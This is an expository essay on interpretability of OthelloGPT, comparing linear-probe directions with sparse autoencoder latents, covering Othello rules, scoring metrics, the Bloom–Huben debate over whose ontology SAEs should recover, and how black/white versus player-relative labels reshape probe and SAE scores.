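# Linear-probe directions as ground truth for sparse autoencoder features in OthelloGPT

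## OthelloGPT, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

OthelloGPT is a neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, like a large language model, but far smaller. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves to find out whether it would build an internal record of the board. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, have kept returning to it because a short program can turn any list of moves into the exact board position. This gives them a rough answer key, which ordinary text lacks, for checking claims about what the network represents.

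A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with labels to read a chosen property from a network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild those same numbers from a few active parts. On OthelloGPT, probes recover the board almost perfectly, while Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board properties. The gap might come from a problem with the autoencoder, the probe, the labels that people chose for the squares, or the score that compares the two methods.

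### The rules of Othello

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board with columns lettered A to H and rows numbered 1 to 8. The four centre squares start full, with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5. Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* use the word "outflank" for this, while research papers mostly use "flank". One move can flank several lines, and the mover must flip every flanked disc to their own colour. A player who cannot flank any discs forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Because four of the 64 squares start full, a game has at most 60 moves.

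An Othello disc can change colour many times. *Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of Brian Rose's Othello handbook, describes a game that Black starts with F5, trapping the white disc on E5 against D5 and turning it black. White plays F6 and turns E5 white again along the diagonal from D4. Black flips it back with E6, and on the sixth move White plays C5 and flips both D5 and E5. E5 has now changed colour four times in six moves. No move is ever played on E5, because the centre squares are never free, so one has to replay the game to know its colour.

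Corners are at the other extreme. A disc in a corner can never flip because the opponent can't place a disc on the far side of it, as British Othello's *Stable discs* explains. Once someone has played A1, its colour depends only on who made that move. Counting odd and even moves can give the wrong player, however, because a forfeited turn leaves no mark in the move list. Some of the 64 squares are therefore much harder to track than others, although a list of board properties treats them all alike.

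### The network and its residual stream

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token (an item in the network's vocabulary) and wrote each game as a sequence of these tokens. Given the game so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next move, and training raises the probability of the move that actually followed. They trained it on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The input doesn't describe the board, so the network could only learn from the order of moves that, for example, B4 and C4 are neighbours.

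The network is small, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters. After training, its top guess was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a version on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

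Those figures cover only the single most probable move, so they slightly overstate how reliably the network plays legally. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had OthelloGPT generate 1,000 whole games by sampling from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. Small chances of error on each move add up over 58 moves. OthelloGPT is very good at playing legal Othello, but it does not implement the rules perfectly.

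What researchers study is mostly what happens between input and output. For every move in the sequence the network maintains a vector of 512 numbers. It begins as a learned code for the move token, and each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. For layer $l$,

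$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l .$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier moves, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Attention in this network cannot use information from later moves, so the vector at move 20 depends only on the first 20 moves. If the network represents the board after move 20, that vector is the obvious place to look. From here on, "activation" means one such vector.

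Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. No individual number among the 512 in an activation therefore has special standing. A property of the board is more likely to correspond to a direction, some fixed mixture of all 512 numbers, and the amount of the property present is then the dot product of the activation with that direction. Probes and SAEs both find directions, but in different ways.

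### Linear probes

Take one square, say C4, and three possible labels for it: empty, mine and theirs, where "mine" means a disc of the player to move. This player-relative labelling comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A linear probe for the square $s$ is a matrix $W_s$ with three rows of 512 weights. Multiplying it by an activation $x$ gives three scores, or logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

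$$p_s(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_{s,k}\cdot x}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_{s,j}\cdot x}}, \qquad k \in \{\text{empty},\ \text{mine},\ \text{theirs}\}.$$

Suppose the logits for C4 are 4 for mine, 1 for theirs and 0 for empty. The probabilities are then roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the disc on C4 belongs to the player to move, the loss is about 0.07. If it belongs to the opponent, the loss is about 3.07. OthelloGPT's weights stay frozen, and the labels come from a program that replays the game.

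With 64 squares and three labels each, a full set of probes has 192 weight vectors, or 98,304 weights. Each vector corresponds to a yes-or-no statement about the position, called a board property, such as "C4 holds a disc of the player to move". Some of these statements are always false, such as those saying that one of the four centre squares is empty. Adding the same vector to all three weight vectors for a square changes their logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The data therefore determine only the differences between the weight vectors, which is why "probe direction" sometimes means a single weight vector and sometimes a difference, such as mine minus theirs.

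The probes are very accurate. Cao and colleagues fitted one using activations from 20,000 games, taken after the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from 0), and held back 15% of the data for testing. It labelled 99.4% of squares in the test data correctly. For comparison, Nanda and colleagues report that always guessing the most common colour for a given square at a given point in the game is right 61.8% of the time.

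### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is trained on the same activations, but without labels. It is trained to reconstruct each activation using a layer of hidden units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. This layer is usually much wider than the activation. For example, the SAEs that Cao and colleagues compared have 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions. The underlying network stays frozen, as it does for any SAE on a language model; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general set-up.

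Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version for OthelloGPT in two lines, the encoder and the decoder:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

The encoder computes one number per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Each latent has its own column in $W_d$, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies that direction by the latent's activation value, does the same for every other active latent, and adds up the results. The sum $\hat{x}$, with a constant vector $b_d$ added in, is the reconstruction. Training minimises

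$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of those values to zero. Karvonen and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the second term by shrinking its activation values and lengthening its directions to compensate.

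The goal is to limit the number of active latents, usually measured by L0, the average number active on one activation. If three activations switch on 2, 3 and 4 latents, L0 is 3. Training cannot minimise L0 directly because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so it penalises the sum of activation values instead. This penalty also makes latents weaker than the best reconstruction would require. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues found that eight SAE designs, each at its own default settings, had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808. For comparison, exactly 64 of the 192 board properties are true of any position, one for each square.

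The method is attractive because its loss doesn't refer to a board, a square or a colour. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stress that it needs only unlabelled activations, so researchers can apply it where they don't know what labels to write. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to say what they have in common. They hope to find latents that *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls interpretable, whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

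With a probe, by contrast, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A probe for C4 predicts only the state of that square, correctly or not, and the rest of the activation is noise for that purpose. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including information that has little to do with the board position. Karvonen and colleagues found that many latents in their SAEs reflected surface properties of the input, such as whether a particular move token was present. Others seemed to detect pieces on particular squares.

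A linear probe reads a property by taking the activation's dot product with the probe direction, whereas an SAE adds decoder directions together to reconstruct the activation. The two directions therefore need not be identical, even when both methods have found the same property.

### Scoring a latent against a board property

To say that a latent "matches" a board property, researchers treat the latent as a classifier and measure how good it is. The simplest way is to pick a threshold and count the latent as firing whenever its activation value exceeds it. Say that C4 holds a disc of the player to move in 100 positions out of some collection, and that a latent fires on 50 positions, 40 of which are among those 100. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 40/50, or 0.8. Its recall, the share of true cases that it catches, is 40/100, or 0.4. F1 combines the two as their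 harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53 .$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A latent that rarely fires, but is nearly always right when it does, therefore gets a low F1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, so random scores give 0.5 on average. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.75.

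When a property is rare, the same latent can look like a success by AUROC and a failure by F1. For example, if there are 10 positive and 1,000 negative positions, and every positive scores above 950 of the negatives and below the other 50, AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch the ten positives also lets in those 50 negatives, so precision is at most 10/60 and F1 is at most 0.29.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs on board games because nobody knows what the ideal set of latents for a language model would be. One of their scores reaches its maximum only when every board property on their list has a latent that classifies it perfectly, though they warn that such scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. This standard is appealing in Othello because a program can compute the true value of all 192 properties after every move, and a linear probe can recover nearly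 all of them from the same 512 numbers that the SAE must reconstruct. Should a good SAE therefore have a latent for each property?

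## Three meanings of ground truth, and the argument from probes

In work on OthelloGPT, "ground truth" can mean the true state of the game, the variables that the model represents and uses, or the concepts that a researcher wants to find. Whether a good SAE should have a latent for every board property depends on which of these it is expected to match. The three overlap so much in Othello that people can easily switch between them without noticing.

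### The game, the model and the researcher

The true state of the game is the simplest of the three meanings. A program can compute it by replaying the moves, and nobody disputes the result. But it includes every true statement about the position, such as "C4 holds a black disc", "C4 holds a disc of the player to move" or "the left half of the board holds an odd number of white discs". The program can label positions for all of these equally well, but the game state doesn't determine which ones are useful to the network. Nobody would fault an SAE for lacking a latent for the last one.

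SAE latents can partly match board properties even when the network has learned nothing about Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of the network with random weights, and the best latent for each board property still reached an average F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the trained network. A latent that partly tracks a square may therefore reflect the moves in the input more than anything the network has learned.

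The variables that the model represents and uses are harder to establish, because researchers have to infer them from experiments instead of computing them with a program. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one piece of evidence. When the probe directions for the 64 squares are projected into two dimensions, neighbouring squares land next to each other and the rows and columns of the board reappear. Each square has its own probe, so nothing in the set-up forces this arrangement. But discs on neighbouring squares often flip in the same move, so the squares' labels are correlated, which could explain some of the resemblance. Whether such a correspondence means that the network represents the board is a further philosophical question.

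Researchers choose which concepts to look for depending on the project, usually from what they already know about the game. An ontology is the set of variables that a person or model uses to describe the board, and the researcher's ontology may differ from the model's.

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires exactly when C4 holds a disc of the player to move. Take 200 positions, 100 with Black to move and 100 with White to move, where C4 is black in 40, white in 40 and empty in 20 of each hundred. The latent fires on 80 positions, and its F1 for "C4 holds a disc of the player to move" is 1. Its F1 for "C4 holds a black disc" is 0.5, because only 40 of the 80 firings are correct and the latent catches only 40 of the 80 black discs. A researcher looking for black discs might well report that the SAE has no latent for C4.

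If we drop the 100 positions with Black to move, the same latent becomes a perfect detector of white discs on C4. Karvonen and colleagues similarly took activations only from the point just before White's move, because they had found that interpretable latents usually track properties relative to the player to move. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but no score computed on those positions can distinguish a latent for "white" from a latent for "mine".

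The latent could still misrepresent the model. If the network stored the colour of C4 separately from whose turn it is, and combined them only in a later layer, the latent would match the player-relative labels perfectly but misdescribe how the network stores the board state. Comparing the latent with board labels could not reveal this, because the labels come from the game, not the network.

### Four premises

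Written out in full, the case for blaming the SAE when a match is missing has four premises:

1. The labels name variables that the model represents.
2. The direction that a linear probe finds for a variable is the model's own direction for it.
3. The score detects a latent that carries the variable.
4. A sound SAE gives each such variable its own latent.

If all of these hold and no latent matches a board property, the SAE has failed. The argument is valid, but unless we know that all four premises are true, a missing match shows only that the SAE has failed or at least one premise is false. Someone who was 90% sure of each premise, and thought them independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). That leaves roughly a one in three chance that something other than the SAE explains the missing match, at least in part.

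The premise about labels can fail even when every label is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a probe on the network's activations with a probe based only on where players have placed discs, ignoring flips. With labels of black, white and empty, the activation probe gets 74.5% of squares right and the placement probe gets 76.8%, so the activations add nothing. With labels of mine, theirs and empty, the figures are 98.6% and 80.8%. A program can convert one set of labels into the other, but only the player-relative set gives a linear probe access to the effects of flipping. The activations might still encode black and white in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

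Even the player-relative labels may divide up the board differently from the network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate linear probes don't describe. A network could have variables for "C4" and for "mine" and bind them together, instead of having 192 unrelated variables.

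The premise about directions matters most when researchers compare a latent and a probe by the angle between them. F1 and AUROC don't involve the probe's direction, since they compare a latent's activations with labels from a program. With these metrics, researchers use the probe only to show that the variable lies along some direction that the SAE could have found.

The evidence for this is fairly good. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports training probes that were 99.4% accurate, removing each square's two probe directions from the activations, and training new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, the same as guessing at random among three labels. (Always guessing the most common label would normally do better than that, so the exact figure is a little puzzling.) If the network kept a second linear copy of the board elsewhere in the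 activation, the new probes should have found it. This shows where the readable information is, but not whether later layers read it from there.

The premise about the score matters because a score can miss information that a latent carries. Suppose a latent has a value of 5 whenever C4 holds a disc of the player to move and 0.5 otherwise. It carries the variable perfectly, but a researcher who counts any value above zero as firing would conclude that it always fires and detects nothing. Karvonen and colleagues try several thresholds and infer from the gap between their SAEs and linear probes that the SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations. But they warn that other ways of rebuilding a board from latents might give qualitatively different results, so some of the gap could come from their rule for rebuilding the board.

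The premise that each variable should get its own latent remains common. Cao and colleagues still describe the goal of SAEs as a one-to-one mapping between learned features and interpretable concepts. Such a mapping requires every latent to stand for one concept and every concept to have one latent. An SAE can meet the first requirement and fail the second. If one latent fires when C4 and D4 are both mine, and another fires when C4 is mine and D4 is theirs, each has a clear meaning but neither matches "C4 is mine". The training loss includes neither requirement, so researchers can only hope that training produces latents that match concepts.

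The argument can also be reversed, so that a mismatch between SAE features and probe directions counts against the probe. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares SAEs with linear probes on OthelloGPT and concludes that SAEs offer "more robust, disentangled insights into compositional features", while probes mainly detect features useful for classification. But using this conclusion to fault the probe requires further assumptions, above all that the SAE's latents are closer to the variables the network uses. The mismatch alone isn't enough to show which reading is correct.

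### "You don't get to pick the ontology"

Joseph Bloom, who had also trained SAEs on OthelloGPT, challenged the argument in a 2024 comment on Huben and colleagues' report. He said that a number of people had expected SAEs to recover directions aligned with the mine and theirs probe directions. He thought it unclear whether latents should classify the board as probes do, except perhaps for latents meaning "this square is a legal move".

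Bloom wrote, "At a high level, you don't get to pick the ontology." He found SAEs exciting because they are unsupervised and can turn up results that nobody expected. SAEs do recover the true features of simple toy models, where researchers arguably know the true ontology. He thought it a stretch to apply the same reasoning to OthelloGPT just because a linear probe can read information that is salient to people.

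Bloom also denied that an SAE should recover something merely because a linear probe can read it. He argued that this expectation requires stronger beliefs about the algorithm the network runs. OthelloGPT must represent enough to predict legal moves as well as it does, but many different sets of concepts might be enough. It could also store them in different ways, for example with a separate unit for each concept, or in superposition, where many concepts share the same dimensions. Researchers had no good description of the network's circuits, so he thought they should be less certain about what an SAE ought to find. Even if the model did represent single squares, he added, the sparsity penalty might favour latents for combinations of them. He concluded that the report claimed too much, because nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to say that the SAEs had failed when they did not recover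 the expected features.

Huben, who posts as Robert_AIZI, agreed that researchers don't get to pick the ontology and said this was part of what interested him. He suggested that OthelloGPT might have both a human-understandable ontology and an alien one, and that SAEs might find many interpretable latents while missing the human-understandable ontology. He asked what would follow if the same thing happened in an artificial general intelligence that people were trying to interpret. He was trying to prove by example that SAEs can find interpretable features in a model that has a human-understandable ontology without finding that ontology.

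A single case is enough for such a proof, and Huben described his result as only an "n=1 demonstration". He acknowledged that some "magic ingredient" in the training might solve the problem, and called Bloom's idea about combinations a plausible failure mode that someone should test. Bloom had also worried that tying the encoder and decoder weights made the SAE worse. Huben trained a version with separate weights and reported a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4.

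A researcher's ontology can affect the choice of an SAE. In the exchange, Bloom asked whether about 122 active latents per activation was too many. Huben was satisfied with that number because an SAE that worked perfectly in the assumed ontology would need 64 active latents for the squares, and presumably others. An SAE with about 122 active latents therefore has enough to represent the board properties, but it could use them to represent something else.

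### Do they contradict each other?

Bloom and Huben can both be right, because they are talking about different things. Bloom is talking about the variables that the model represents and uses. If those aren't single squares, the lack of latents for single squares is not an error in the SAE. Huben is worried about the concepts that a researcher wants to find. A researcher who needs to know about square C4 has a problem if no latent corresponds to it, whether or not the SAE describes the network correctly.

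Huben and Bloom come closer to a real disagreement over whether the human-understandable ontology exists in the model. Huben's example needs it to exist there, and his report infers that it does mainly from the fact that probes could read it. Bloom rejects that inference. If readability were the only evidence, the example would show only that a classifier trained with labels can detect things for which an SAE has no latent, which is not very surprising. But Huben could also draw on the work of Nanda and colleagues, who had already changed the network's predicted moves by editing activations along probe directions. The network evidently uses the information. This still doesn't establish that it uses 192 separate variables, so Bloom's doubt about what an SAE should find remains.

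The two positions fit well with a distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) between acting on known concepts, which a researcher specifies beforehand, and discovering unknown ones, which are the output. The negative results the paper reviews all concern known concepts. On 113 yes-or-no text tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the language model's own activations. In another evaluation, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts. The paper suggests that this is because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The successes it cites are open-ended, such as finding which concepts in news headlines predict engagement.

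By this standard, the Othello test evaluates SAEs on what they are worst at, since Huben and colleagues fixed the board properties in advance. But Huben used those properties as a sample of concepts known to matter, in order to judge how many important concepts an SAE might miss where nobody has labels. He wasn't proposing SAEs as a way to read the board, which probes already do almost perfectly. His worry still applies when SAEs are used to find unknown concepts, because an SAE that misses most of the concepts people can check may also miss many of the unknown ones. How far this carries over depends on whether single squares are typical of the concepts that matter elsewhere, which can't be determined from one small network trained on random games.

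Huben restated the worry as a probability in June 2024, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, his notes on a report in which the AI company Anthropic applied SAEs to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had measured how often a latent's concept is relevant when the latent fires. Huben wanted to know the chance that an SAE finds a feature, given that the feature is important:

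$$P(\text{found by the SAE} \mid \text{important}).$$

An SAE with ten latents that are always relevant when they fire would score perfectly on Anthropic's measure, even if it missed a thousand other important features.

As a rough check, Huben took 22 safety-relevant features listed for an SAE with 1 million latents and looked for related ones in the list for an SAE with 34 million. He found 7 and concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, which Huben accepted as plausible, so 7 of 22 may be too low. Another commenter, one of Huben's co-authors, doubted that the Othello result showed SAEs miss relevant features, but did not explain why.

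### Who chooses the list

Karvonen and colleagues chose the board properties from their knowledge of the games, so their warning about researchers' preconceptions applies to their own list. They say the list may leave out relevant features or strategic concepts. For chess, it includes strategic properties such as pins, some taken from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. For Othello, they left out strategy because the network had learned from random legal moves.

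Karvonen and colleagues' Othello list has 128 properties, one for each colour on each square, and none for empty squares. The nine latents that Huben and colleagues first reported all detected whether a square was empty, so none of them would have matched a property on the list. Yet "C4 is empty" is as much a fact about the game as "C4 is mine", and the network needs that information to avoid illegal moves.

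## Labels: black and white, or current player and opponent

The assumption that the labels name variables in the model has already failed once on OthelloGPT. Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white, as an Othello player would. The probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. On a network with random weights, the lowest error rate was 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could read. They concluded that if the network did represent the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". The error rate of a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, but never dropped below 25% on the random network.

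Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe but labelled each disc mine or theirs instead of black or white, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) made the same comparison in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, using a network of the same size that they trained themselves, and got nearly the same numbers. Both papers measured accuracy at eight successive points in the network, and the table gives the percentage of squares the probe labelled correctly at five of them. The figures for the original network come from Nanda and colleagues' paper.

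| Network, probe and labels | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 5 | Point 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Original, nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Original, linear, mine/theirs/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Retrained, linear, black/white/empty | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
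| Retrained, linear, mine/theirs/empty | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

The first column probably refers to different points in the network in different rows. In Nanda and colleagues' notation, it comes before the first layer, where an activation contains only the latest move and its position in the sequence. That fits the 62.2% in the top row, since always guessing the most common colour gets 61.8%. It can't be right for the 90.9% in the original network's mine-or-theirs row, which almost matches Hazineh and colleagues' figure for the output of the first layer. That row therefore seems to start one layer later than the two above it. The mismatch hardly affects the comparison, because no linear probe in the table gets above 75.8% with black-and-white labels.

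The labels also affect how accuracy changes across layers. With mine and theirs, accuracy climbs through most of the network, but with black and white it is flat from the first layer onwards. A researcher who had only the black and white labels might conclude that the later layers add nothing to the model's representation of the board.

Even 75% overstates how well the black-and-white probe identifies disc colours, because it includes the empty squares. In a full game, $60-k$ squares are empty after move $k$, which averages 30 of 64, or 46.9%, over the first 59 moves. (Li and colleagues' main text gives 52.95% as the error rate for always guessing empty, which agrees, although a footnote has 47%.) A probe that labelled every empty square correctly and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right $0.469 + 0.531 \times 0.5 \approx 73\%$ of the time. If the probe labels every empty square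 correctly, an accuracy of 75% means it gets only about 53% of discs right. Li and colleagues' own best result, 79.6%, would mean about 62%. With player-relative labels, the best probe gets over 99% of discs right.

### Black and white as a product

To see why relabelling makes such a difference, take a single occupied square. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

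$$c = m \times t .$$

When Black is to move, "mine" means black. When White is to move, it means white. Plotting $m$ from left to right and $t$ from bottom to top puts the four possible cases at the corners of a square:

| | $m=-1$ (theirs) | $m=+1$ (mine) |
|---|---|---|
| $t=+1$ (Black to move) | white disc | black disc |
| $t=-1$ (White to move) | black disc | white disc |

The black discs are on one diagonal and the white discs on the other. A linear probe has to separate them with a straight line, but no such line exists. Suppose some score $am + bt + d$ were positive at both black corners and negative at both white ones. The scores at the black corners, $a+b+d$ and $-a-b+d$, add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be positive. The scores at the white corners, $-a+b+d$ and $a-b+d$, also add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be negative, which is a contradiction.

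Having 512 dimensions instead of two doesn't help. Say the activation is $x = m\,u + t\,v + r$, where $u$ and $v$ are the directions for the two variables and $r$ is everything unrelated to this disc's colour. A probe with weights $w$ then computes

$$w\cdot x + d = (w\cdot u)\,m + (w\cdot v)\,t + w\cdot r + d ,$$

which is the same score as before with some noise added. A linear probe could read black and white only if the network multiplied $m$ by $t$ and stored the result along another direction. The poor results with black-and-white labels are evidence that it doesn't, or at least not cleanly.

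If the four cases are equally common, the weights for $m$ and $t$ that minimise cross-entropy are both zero, so the trained probe can only guess, which fits the estimate of 53%. Black and white discs both average zero on $m$ and on $t$, so the gradient of the loss is zero at those weights, and because the loss is convex, this is its minimum. A straight line can get three of the four corners right, which would identify 75% of discs, but its cross-entropy is higher.

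A nonlinear probe doesn't have this problem, because two hidden units are enough to do the multiplication:

$$m \times t = \text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1 .$$

The right-hand side is $2-1=1$ if $m$ and $t$ agree and $0-1=-1$ if they disagree. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could therefore have read two linear variables and multiplied them itself. Its high accuracy shows that the network has the information needed to work out which discs are black and which are white, but not that it stores the board nonlinearly.

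### What the network computes easily

Empty squares stayed readable under the old labels because "empty" means the same thing in both schemes, whatever the value of $t$. Emptiness is also easy to compute. Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the move list, so counting the token's appearances is enough. Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the input.

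Nanda and colleagues traced how the network distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each played move to later positions, and that information points almost directly against the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The probe's accuracy at separating empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% before these heads act to 98.9% immediately afterwards, before the first MLP.

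Colour is harder because it depends on flips as well as on the list of moves. Some evidence for the player-relative labels comes from attention heads rather than probes. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move, so each head attends to either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues classify about 87% of the heads in their network's fourth layer as attending to the current player's moves, and 12.5% as attending to the opponent's. They found both kinds even in a single-layer network.

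Hazineh and colleagues argue that player-relative labels suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. At the start of a game, Black can play D3 because D4 is white and D5 is black. The player-relative pattern "D3 empty, D4 theirs, D5 mine" makes D3 legal for either player at any point in the game. With black and white labels, the network would need one pattern for Black's moves and another for White's. It could still store the colours and convert them later, so the argument makes player-relative labels plausible but doesn't prove that the network uses them.

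A black disc in a corner stays black for the rest of the game, but its label usually switches between "current player" and "opponent" after each move. Cao and colleagues, who plotted how a probe's readings change from one move to the next, caution that this switching comes from the labelling convention and isn't a finding about the model. A program that kept a board in memory with these labels would have to relabel the discs whenever the turn changed. OthelloGPT has no stored board to relabel, because it computes a separate vector after each move.

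### The same autoencoder under two sets of labels

An SAE's training loss contains no labels, so relabelling the squares can't change its latents, but it can change its score a great deal. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for every player-relative property, so that its coverage over the 128 properties that concern discs is 1. Suppose also that Black and White are to move equally often, and that each square is equally likely to hold a black or a white disc whoever is to move. If we score the same SAE for black and white discs instead, each latent's F1 drops to 0.5, as in the earlier example of C4. Coverage therefore also falls to 0.5, slightly below the 0.52 that Karvonen and colleagues report for their best real SAE on Othello.

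Training a better SAE wouldn't solve this. In the standard design, thresholding a latent divides activations by a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. If the network encodes $m$ and $t$ linearly but not their product, no single latent can detect "C4 is black" perfectly. When the four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, the best possible F1 is 0.8, from a latent that fires for both black combinations and one white combination (precision 2/3, recall 1). A latent that fires whenever C4 is occupied gets 0.67, although it carries no information about colour. Two latents, one for each black combination, could together identify black discs perfectly, but a score based on the best single latent gives each of them only 0.67.

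Any standard SAE trained on such activations would therefore fail when scored against black-and-white labels, however well it had learned. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only before White's moves, which fixes $t$ at $-1$, so $c=-m$ and there is no product to compute. Their main text lists properties for black and white discs, while an appendix says that they score "mine" and "yours", but in these positions the two lists differ only in their names.

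According to the appendix, linear probes on chess-playing networks also work only for player-relative labels. One of the chess latents that Karvonen and colleagues illustrate fires for a knight on e2 or e7. They suggest that it might detect an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. Because the SAE learned this latent without labels, the latent gives some independent support to the player-relative description, though it is only one latent from a different game.

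Cao and colleagues keep positions from both players' turns and score SAEs on all 192 player-relative properties. They replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues describe assigning mine and theirs by odd and even moves, which gives every disc the opposite label after a forfeit, until another forfeit corrects the count. If this affected 5% of positions, and mine and theirs were equally common, a perfect "C4 is mine" latent would get an F1 of 0.95.

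Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues compare the same SAE's scores under both sets of labels. The drop from 1 to 0.5 is calculated for an ideal SAE. A real SAE's latents already match the board less closely, so its score might drop less.

### Could the player-relative labels be wrong too?

The player-relative labels could also be wrong, but the failure of the black and white labels isn't much evidence for that. It shows that a sensible guess can be wrong and that the error can be mistaken for a discovery about the network, in this case that it stores the board nonlinearly. The player-relative labels are a different guess, and rejecting them requires a specific reason because they pass the test that black and white failed, the attention heads fit them, and adding the corresponding probe directions to activations changes the predicted moves as expected.

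Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They give the example of a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but the squared distance is the quantity Newton's law uses. On this view, whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which variable the researcher looks for.

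Mine, theirs and empty may not be three separate variables. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* trains a probe that learns one set of vectors for the squares, another for the three labels, and a way of combining them. The probe needs at least two dimensions for the labels. In the paper's plot of the three label vectors, the main axis separates empty from occupied and the second separates the current player from the opponent. The probe reaches 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many weights as separate linear probes use. This suggests that the network might store whether a square is occupied and whose disc is on it as two variables that work the same way on every square. The player-relative labels would still be true and readable, but they would combine two variables that the network stores separately.

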